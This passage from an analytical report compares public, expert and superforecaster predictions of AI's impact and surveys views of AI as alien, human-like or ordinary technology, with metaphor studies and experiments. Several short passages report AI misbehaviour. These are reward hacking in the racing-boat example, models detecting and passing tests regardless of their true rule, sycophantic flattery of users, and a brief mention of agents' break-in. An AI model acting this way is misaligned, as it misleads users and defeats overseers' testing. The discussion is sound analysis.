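The means are good enough to rank the groups and show which way each one moved. The public had the lowest mean in both years, and its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 of a level to 0.81. Because the levels are ranks, the gap doesn't measure an amount of impact, and the means of 7.25 for the public and 8.06 for the experts don't show that the public expects AI to matter 10% less.

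The means also don't show which levels gained probability. Between the two surveys, the average probability experts gave to level 8 or above (AI matters at least as much as electricity) rose from 63% to 70%, but the probability they gave to level 9 or above (at least as much as agriculture) rose only from 32% to 35%. These averages may include people who answered only once, so a difference of three points could be noise. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

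Superforecasters raised their forecasts the most. In 2025 they were about halfway between the public and the experts, and their most common first choice was level 7, the technology of the decade. Nine months later it was level 8, and the gap between them and the experts had shrunk from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, even though the experts had raised their forecasts too. The public's forecasts hardly changed, although a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Perhaps people noticed the progress but did not conclude that AI would matter more in the end, or perhaps LEAP's public respondents, being keener than most, had already expected this progress.

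### The wider comparison

Murphy and colleagues compared the public's and experts' forecasts on 68 questions from the first three surveys, choosing questions where either a higher or a lower answer clearly meant more progress in AI. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. The difference was not statistically significant on the other 9%.

The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions. LEAP questions often cover several years, with a low, middle and high estimate for each, and every combination of year and estimate counts as a separate forecast. The question about AI-discovered drugs accounts for nine of the 68. The 71% is a fair description of this set of forecasts, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure from 68 independent comparisons would be.

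| Forecast made in 2025 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of new drugs' US sales that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same share, 2040 | 15% | 25% |

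These figures are medians, and individual forecasts from the two groups overlap a great deal. There is hardly any question on which one person's forecast would show which group they belonged to. If an expert and a member of the public were picked at random, the expert would forecast faster progress about 58% of the time, averaged over the 68 forecasts and ignoring ties. Murphy and colleagues report this as a 16-point difference (58 minus 42).

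Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, gives the experts' forecast for work hours in 2030 as 80% in its highlights but 18% in its text. The correct figure is 18%. Murphy and colleagues report it repeatedly, and their other results rule out 80%. Only a quarter of the experts forecast 30% or more, and the median expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 28%. The best estimate for November 2024 was about 4%, so even 18% would mean more than a fourfold rise in six years.

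The public expected more than the experts did on a few matters. Four of these exceptions come from the drugs question, where the public gave higher figures for 2027 and a higher low estimate for 2030. The reason seems to be a gap in knowledge. One expert pointed out that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the American approval process, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have begun the last stage of trials. Someone who didn't know that would naturally guess too high for 2027. The delay matters much less by 2040, and the public's forecast for that year is well below the experts'.

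The public also gave slightly more weight than the experts to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 (26% against 23%), though *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misread that question. Murphy and colleagues count a higher forecast of AI's electricity use as a forecast of more progress. Experts expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, but someone who thinks data centres waste a huge amount of power could give an even higher figure without expecting AI to get any better.

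All the groups gave similar odds that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040.

### Eight-hour tasks

The public expects AI to handle long software tasks later than experts and superforecasters do. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

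When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. If it kept doubling every 131 days, the pace METR had measured since 2023 for tasks that models complete half the time, it would reach eight hours in early March 2027. All three groups were therefore forecasting a slowdown, and the public was forecasting an extreme one. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, not far from the other groups' forecasts, so its answers imply that going from three hours to eight would take about another decade.

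The two medians may come from different people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of so many years. Respondents probably treated the questions separately, adding a bit to the current record for this year's forecast and, when asked about a full working day, choosing a date that felt suitably distant. Anyone who had worked out the doubling time would have noticed that the two answers were inconsistent.

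### Harms and benefits

The public gave lower odds of an AI disaster than experts did in a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, even though polls show so much fear of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports respondents' estimates of how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

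Roughly a third of Americans give the most alarmed answer when pollsters ask about human extinction, yet the median member of LEAP's public sees only a 35% chance that AI will cause even one accident or attack on this far smaller scale by 2050. That median is compatible with a sizeable minority expecting something terrible, and LEAP's public seems to like AI more than most people do. Respondents may also have had different events in mind. Forecasters who explained their answers most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and a single power grid failure could pass the $100 billion threshold without anyone building a weapon. Someone thinking of killer robots would give much lower odds than someone thinking of a grid failure.

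Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which asked about benefits. Experts thought that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but saw a smaller difference between the two cases. Because the question specified how good AI had become, the answers show that the public expects rapid progress to change less than experts do, even when it takes that progress as given. Superforecasters also saw a smaller difference than the experts did.

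That survey closed on 7 July 2026, before most of the summer's incidents and the autumn's warnings from AI companies, so the public's answers here cannot show whether those events changed anyone's forecast.

### Why the public expects less

Members of the public may know less about AI than experts do. LEAP shows everyone the same background and past data, such as driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024 (about 0.27%). But a page of background does not teach people everything experts have learned from years of following the field.

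The superforecasters are the best evidence for this explanation. They were chosen for their forecasting of geopolitics and didn't need to know anything about AI, but they spend three times as long on a survey as the public does. Their answers statistically matched the experts' on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Capable outsiders who do the reading usually seem to end up near the experts.

Technical knowledge seems to have a limited effect on forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. The groups were small, so the study could have missed real differences. But if understanding how models work raised people's forecasts, the computer scientists' forecasts should be noticeably higher than the economists'.

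Careless answers do not explain the gap either. Murphy and colleagues split 832 of the public respondents into a more accurate and a less accurate group, using their earlier forecasts on 24 short-term questions, such as the price of Meta's shares at the end of May 2025. The two groups gave indistinguishable answers on half of the 68 forecasts. On the rest, the more accurate group expected less progress slightly more often than it expected more. It tended to give lower figures for driverless cars and AI-discovered drugs, which put it further from the experts on driverless cars in 2030 and drug sales in 2040. Accuracy was only weakly linked to these answers, and people who predict share prices well may still know little about AI, so the test is stronger evidence against carelessness than against ignorance.

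A second explanation is that the public distrusts large claims. People have heard for a decade that driverless cars were about to take over, and "a bit more than now" has often been a sound forecast. If distrust explains the gap between experts and the public, the gap should be widest for the high estimates, and it is. For driverless cars in 2030, the low estimate of a randomly chosen expert would exceed that of a randomly chosen member of the public about 56 times in 100. The figure is 63 for middle estimates and 67 or 68 for high ones. The forecasts for AI-discovered drugs in 2040 show nearly the same pattern. Most of the public accepts that AI will spread but doubts that it could spread enormously.

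Anchoring could also produce this pattern. LEAP's respondents see the current figure as they answer, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. For work hours, that figure was 2%, an early estimate that economists later revised upwards. The public's forecast of 10% was five times that figure, and the experts' forecast was nine times. Someone who adjusts too little from 2% will give the same kind of low forecast as someone who has deliberately discounted hype.

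The two groups may also read the questions differently. This can happen even with careful wording. Murphy and colleagues had to discard a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways. The phrase "net impact" in the question on Silver's scale could also be misread. Silver's levels don't depend on whether an effect is good or bad, but a respondent could think "net" means subtracting the harm from the good. Someone who expected enormous benefits and enormous damage would then choose a low level. The public would do this more often than the experts if it expected more damage, and it is more pessimistic about AI. Only 37% of the public, against 58% of experts, thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions. Nobody seems to have tested whether respondents read the phrase this way. Asking the question without the word "net" would be an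 easy way to find out.

Misreading cannot fully explain the gap between the public and experts, because the gap also appears on simple questions like the one about ride-hailing. Caution, or staying close to the number on the screen, fits more of these results than any other explanation. The exception is the question about eight-hour tasks, where the public's date is so hard to reconcile with recent progress that missing information is the more likely cause.

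### Whether the public is wrong

Public forecasts that differ from the experts' can't yet be called wrong, because most of them concern 2030 or 2040 and the experts themselves disagree widely. On work hours, the middle half of expert forecasts ranged from 9% to 30%, so a member of the public who said 10% was within that range. Across the questions that asked for a range, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

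Superforecasters have the strongest forecasting record, though on other subjects, and they do not always agree with the experts. They expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, closer to the public's 12% than to the experts' 20%. Their forecast for drugs, measured as a share of new drugs' sales in 2040, was 45%, higher than the experts' 25% and the public's 15%. If superforecasters are the best guide, the public's forecast was too low for drugs and, if anything, too high for driverless cars.

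In an earlier tournament by the same institute, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how far AI would get by 2025. If today's experts are making the same mistake, the public's forecasts will be even less accurate, because the public expects less progress than the experts do.

The public's answers also suggest overconfidence, even before the 2030 outcomes are known. On driverless cars, the typical member of the public gave a high estimate of 20%, meaning they saw a one-in-four chance that the true figure would be higher. Yet a quarter of the public gave a middle estimate of 29% or more. People who disagree this much, and have no special reason to trust their own judgment over others', should give wider ranges. Experts did somewhat better on the same question. Their typical high estimate was 35%, and a quarter of them gave a middle estimate of 40% or more.

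## Descriptions of AI as alien, as human-like and as ordinary technology

LEAP measures how much people expect AI to matter, but not what sort of thing they think it is. Someone who sees AI as a new kind of creature and someone who sees it as a better search engine could give the same forecast for 2040 but react quite differently to the next piece of news. Most writers on the subject describe AI as alien, as human-like or as an ordinary technology.

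### AI as alien

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from shortly before the 2024 American election, he explained that by "alien" he means that AI thinks and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. He also claims that AI is an agent rather than a tool because, unlike a printing press, it can choose which books to print.

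A person could accept that AI is an agent without accepting that it is alien, or the reverse. Human employees are agents but not alien. General anaesthetics are tools, even though doctors used them for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Harari's worry depends on both claims, because it is about trusting an agent that people do not understand. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, Harari (2025) asked an audience in Beijing how people who cannot trust one another could trust an unknown alien intelligence.

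Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls AI a "creature" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark thinks, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He is frightened because nobody can fully explain or predict what goes on inside them.

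His reason is that AI companies grow their systems more than they make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI, draw the same distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a network's design, its training data and a rule for scoring its output. They do not write the procedure that turns a question into an answer.
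2. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, until the output scores well.
3. The score depends only on the output, so any internal procedure that gives the right output in the training cases will score equally well.
4. Procedures that agree on the training cases can disagree on others.
5. Good behaviour in familiar cases is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

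Clark's example is a boat in a racing video game. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a system that OpenAI had trained to play the game for points. The boat circled in the middle of the course instead of finishing the race, repeatedly hitting a high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire. The example is memorable but slightly awkward, because the boat's makers could see at once that it was doing exactly what its score rewarded. A system that scored well for the wrong reason, but showed this only after people had come to rely on it, would illustrate the argument better and be more dangerous.

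The strength of the evidence from good behaviour depends on the tests. Suppose engineers think the odds are 9 to 1 that a system follows the rule they wanted rather than another rule that would pass all the same tests. A thousand passes would leave the odds at 9 to 1, because the system would pass every test under either rule. If the unwanted rule would instead fail one test in a hundred, a system following it would have only a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of passing 500 tests in a row, and 500 passes would raise the odds to about 1,400 to 1. The argument for describing AI as alien is therefore strong only where tests miss the cases in which the two rules differ.

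An AI system may behave differently after testing because the world changes, or because the system can tell when it is being tested. Clark was struck that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, showed much stronger signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models. A system that recognises tests could pass every one, whatever rule it follows.

People pose the same problem in principle, since no employer inspects a new bookkeeper's brain. But employers know a great deal about how people tend to behave, and a bookkeeper who was honest in her last three jobs will probably be honest in the next. Calling AI "alien" is a way of warning that this background knowledge does not carry over to it.

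None of this shows that AI will have large effects. An alien intelligence could be weak, and a person who accepts all five steps could still expect AI to be a level 7 technology on Silver's scale. Clark expects much more because he has watched AI improve for a decade as companies used more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle ahead.

### AI as human-like

Harari himself gives a reason to doubt that AI is wholly alien. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told a Davos audience that AI's mastery of language threatens human identity, because humans have defined themselves by their ability to think and use words. AI learned its language from people, so it has presumably picked up other things from them too.

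The case for describing AI as human-like starts from the fact that language models learn to predict text that people wrote. To predict an angry letter or a sales pitch well, a model has to capture how angry people and salespeople write. When a company then trains the model to be a helpful assistant, the model seems likely to build that character out of the human patterns it already has. This is a reply to the third step of the alien argument. Many procedures could produce the right output, but training does not pick among them at random. If it favours procedures that resemble human ones, a model in an unfamiliar situation should behave much as a person with that character would.

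A chatbot can seem like a person even if no such person exists. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. Readers can predict fairly well what Peter Rabbit will do near a vegetable garden without believing he exists.

Flattery is a useful test case. In the newsletter that carried his speech, Clark summarised a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In disputes where a crowd of readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models told that person they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality.

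Flattery is a very human habit, and anyone who knew that companies train models on people's ratings might have guessed that the models would flatter. The behaviour therefore fits the human-like description quite well. Clark instead sees it as a sign that nobody can quite get AI to behave appropriately. When a friend of his announces during manic episodes that he is moving to Antarctica, Clark tells him to go to bed and see how he feels in the morning. Clark suggests that a chatbot would say "you're absolutely right!" Both readings seem correct, because people also flatter, but not to this extent.

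If AI is human-like, forecasters can use what they know about people. They might ask what happened to wages in places where many capable junior workers arrived at once. But even if each system behaves exactly like a person, the comparison fails at scale, because a million copies of one system may all make the same mistake at once, unlike a million clerks, who make different mistakes at different times.

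### AI as an ordinary technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the view of AI as ordinary technology its best-known name. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject treating it as a separate species.

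Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both are at level 8 on Silver's scale, the level to which LEAP's experts gave the most weight, so a person can hold the normal-technology view and expect AI to matter as much as the typical expert does. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Clark largely about how soon AI will change society, which they expect to take decades, and about what controls the pace.

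Their argument divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates them with programming:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Software that people tailor to themselves in extreme detail |

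Different things slow each stage. A model can do well in tests and still make a poor product. Prospect, a British magazine, reports two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples: systems for predicting sepsis often failed when hospitals tried them on real patients, and self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads. Users then need time to learn how to use a new product. The last stage is the slowest and least certain, because it may require firms to reorganise or legislatures to act. In a September 2025 companion guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

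They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. In law and scientific research, faster work may only intensify competition. If lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case doesn't end any sooner.

The effects of AI can therefore be slow even if AI progresses quickly. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in the summer of 2025. They found this strange, and wrote that a weak new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less sympathetic.

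Their evidence on adoption is somewhat mixed. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives that figure for users of the free version and less than 7% for paying users. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

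These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and one of them can be used against the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of thinking models because it chose automatically when to use one. A year of user learning had not produced such a rise. The barrier was that users had to pick the model from a menu, and better technology removed it. Hospital liability rules will not change so easily, but this example suggests that AI can sometimes speed up its own adoption.

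*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal technology", even though effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. A slow start does prove little, since an exponential process also starts slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on the slow start than on its causes, and critics would need to show that those causes will disappear.

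Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems, is the most likely way for the limits that "AI as Normal Technology" describes to disappear. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but gives this as the reason it might be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on AI's power mostly lie outside the systems. A self-improving AI would still have to wait for regulatory approval, for example. They concede in a footnote, however, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Their reply is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for software or mathematics, where an AI needs few permissions.

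*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the "AI as normal technology" view is misnamed if it allows systems resembling AGI to take over much of human work within a few decades. An article in the legal journal Jotwell predicts that people will misinterpret the label but suggests this could be constructive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. The ambiguity matters when interpreting polls, because a respondent who calls AI "a normal technology" might mean that it is like electricity or like a dishwasher.

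Farrell and colleagues, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, also think AI has precedents, but different ones. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price condenses a huge amount of information about supply and demand into one number. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but buyers can still act on it. A large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), one of the colleagues, calls such models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

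Describing AI models as cultural technologies denies them minds of their own but doesn't play down their importance. Farrell and colleagues say that seeing models this way makes their potential impact greater, though they don't know whether it will match that of print or markets. Silver puts the printing press at level 9 on his scale of technological impact, so the comparison is with a transformative technology.

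The choice of comparison also leads forecasters to different questions. Those who compare AI to electricity will ask about productivity, while those who compare it to print will ask whether AI makes culture more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is common in their training data. They will also ask whether the owners of models can get writers' work cheaply.

The weak point of this view is its claim that large models are not agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the claim in *AI as Social Technology* in May 2026, calling the contrary view a category error. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents carried out their break-in, which is unlike anything a library catalogue has done. One could reply that engineers had built those agents by adding goals and tools to a model, and that the model alone is still a kind of library. But most of the social effects will come from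 the systems companies build, whatever one calls the model inside them.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

Supporters of all these descriptions call AI's effects unpredictable, but they mean different things by it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the most sweeping claim, that humans cannot foresee what happens once superhuman intelligence exists. He argued that predicting what a far better mind would do requires thinking as well as it does.

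In a note that Clark quotes, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used similar language, writing that AI surpassing human intelligence would bring "rapid and unpredictable changes to the economy and society". The bank then described two possible results, an end to scarcity and human extinction. On Vinge's view, we cannot know enough about what would follow to describe even these.

Games show that one can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing how it comes about. A club chess player cannot tell which move a grandmaster will choose, but she can be confident of losing. Chess ratings express this in a formula. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

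1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves.

The most famous unforeseen move came in 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. CleanTechnica (2024) quotes Harari's account of move 37, which AlphaGo's makers could not explain even after the program had won. Harari takes the move as proof that AI is unfathomable. He is right, but this did not make the winner harder to predict, because a player that keeps finding strong moves is very likely to win even if nobody understands them.

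One can predict that a player will win without predicting its moves, but only if one knows what the player is trying to achieve. Everyone knew that AlphaGo was trying to win at Go. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly predict in their title that humanity loses, so they need a premise about what the AI would want. The argument that AI is alien is supposed to provide that premise, but it shows only that a system's aims may differ from what its makers intended. Showing that those aims would be fatal takes a further argument. Vinge's limit on prediction doesn't help show this, because it rules out confident forecasts of catastrophe as firmly as forecasts of abundance.

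Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's social effects are unpredictable, but they attribute this to the way people and technology interact, as with cars and social media, rather than to superhuman minds. They note that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had warned of did not happen. They consider technical progress easier to predict than social effects, which they say nobody can foresee three to five years ahead, even if the technology stops improving.

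Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would remove this uncertainty. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, because good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy that the available data allow. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the rival scenario *AI 2027*, replied that humans did not evolve to make accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached any limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology.

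This dispute also matters for the chess comparison, because the stronger player wins less reliably in games that involve more chance. A grandmaster almost never loses to a club player, but a poker champion loses many hands to beginners, even though the champion comes out ahead in the long run. If society is more like poker, even a far superior intelligence would often see its plans fail, and forecasters should be less confident about the result.

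Each kind of unpredictability affects a forecast about 2040 differently. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 30% chance of arriving by then. If she accepts Vinge's limit, she can forecast wages or life expectancy only for the other 70% of cases, and should say that she has no forecast for the rest. She could probably still answer LEAP's question about magnitude by putting most of the 30% on levels 9 and 10, although Vinge's limit, strictly applied, would rule out even that. If she prefers the chess comparison, she might forecast that firms with the best AI will outcompete the others, but not how. If she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, she can use earlier technologies to estimate how fast AI will spread, but should expect to be wrong about its side effects.

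### The metaphors people choose themselves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,933 people for *From tools to thieves*, a study of how ordinary Americans picture AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and surveyed about 1,000 a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The participants matched the American population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, though people who sign up for online studies may know AI better than most.

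Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. One compared AI to a tame wolf, and another to an uncle who is right half the time. The researchers blocked copying and pasting and removed answers that seemed too similar to ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged those groups by hand into 20 types. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%).

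Cheng and colleagues did not sort the types into alien, human-like and ordinary, but their counts allow a rough attempt:

| Description | Types of metaphor | Share of all metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror, synthesizer | 39% |
| Human-like | Brain, assistant, child, teacher, friend, thief | 28% |
| Strange or non-human | Genie, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm, god, folklore character | 12% |
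| Hard to place | Robot, "future shaper" | 12% |
| No type assigned | | 10% |

Sorting the descriptions differently would change the figures, but "ordinary" would probably still be the largest category. Few members of the public seem to have shared Clark's picture of AI as a mysterious creature, at least until August 2024.

Over the period, however, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor on how human-like, warm and competent it made AI sound. Human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These changes came before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so the public may well use different metaphors now.

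### What a metaphor shows about belief

Metaphors may reveal views that people cannot easily state. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people treated computers as social beings without realising that they saw them as human-like. A survey that asked people directly would miss this. But the scores depend heavily on how the software measures language.

To score human-likeness, a language model estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a much likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", though the participant may have meant only that AI explains things. Software scores warmth by measuring whether an answer is closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. In the researchers' own examples, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" wrongly scored as warm, while "a forever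 friend" who "cant get up and leave" scored as cold. Such errors may average out over 11,790 answers, but they make a 41% rise in warmth difficult to interpret. The warmth scale also runs from −1 to 1, so a large percentage rise can be a tiny change if the starting point is near zero.

Polls from about the same time only partly support a big rise in warmth. YouGov found less concern about human extinction, but Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed.

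Participants' metaphors were somewhat related to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. Human-like metaphors did not always go with greater trust. Women and non-binary people used more of them than men, but trusted AI less.

The study can't show whether metaphors shape beliefs or express them, but experiments on other subjects suggest that metaphors can shape beliefs. Cheng and colleagues describe research in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". If metaphors for AI work the same way, calling it a creature or a normal technology could influence what people want done about it, regardless of which description is more accurate.

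The metaphors provide very little evidence of how much change people expect from AI, because Cheng and colleagues asked participants how AI works, not how much change it will bring. Only 5% of the answers were mainly about AI's effect on the future, and even those varied on how large it would be. One participant called AI "a tech fad" with some useful applications to come. Another compared it to the arrival of smartphones and, a few lines later, to handing a caveman an object that makes fires and wheels, which are technologies of the millennium on Silver's scale.

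## Randomised experiments on what changes people's expectations

An experiment can show whether the words people use for AI shape their beliefs or only express them, which the survey of metaphors could not do. The researcher randomly assigns each participant a message. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the message. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to test descriptions of AI, warnings about it, dates for its arrival and a session of hands-on use. Most of these experiments measured worry, attitudes or policy views, and only some asked what people expected to happen.

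### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI in November 2024. Three groups watched different videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same narrator and explanation of how models learn from data. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

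The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The group rated emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) about half a point higher, but there was no gap for bodily capacities. The other two videos hardly affected beliefs about minds but did affect other attitudes. Trust in what models write averaged 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, so making AI seem more like a mind did not make it seem more dependable.

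In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and got the same result. They found the effect again nine months later, but because the participants were new, they did not show that it lasts nine months in any one person.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. The articles had two versions that differed only in wording. Where one stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other stated that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions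 on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether safety testing works, who is to blame for harms, and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which concerned how good AI would be at teaching.

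These two results are compatible. The companion video made a claim about what language models are, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the verbs. The studies also measured different outcomes. A video might persuade someone that a chatbot has something like intentions without changing her mind about whether it will replace her doctor. But a single reading session is weak evidence of the effect of encountering the same language every day for years.

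Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of describing AI as alien. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because "alien" usually comes with the claim that AI is dangerous. To separate these effects, researchers would need two texts that make the same claims about how powerful and how safe AI is, with only one describing AI as deeply unlike humans.

### Warnings of catastrophe

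Hou and colleagues did test a warning, by having a fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from articles on catastrophic risks. One suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the group took a worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor in favour of a change was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A large factor means that opinion almost certainly changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. The result for safety testing is also less reliable than its factor suggests. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, and this part of the analysis had no control group, so some of the change could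 come from the difference in questions.

The warning did not clearly change what people expected AI to do. On the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, the data fitted "no change" seven times better than a change, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive. The warning seems to have made people like AI less without making them expect larger effects from it. This fits the polls, in which people's concern about AI is a poor guide to how large they expect its effects to be.

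Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. They surveyed 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second round. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

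| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | First result | Result in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

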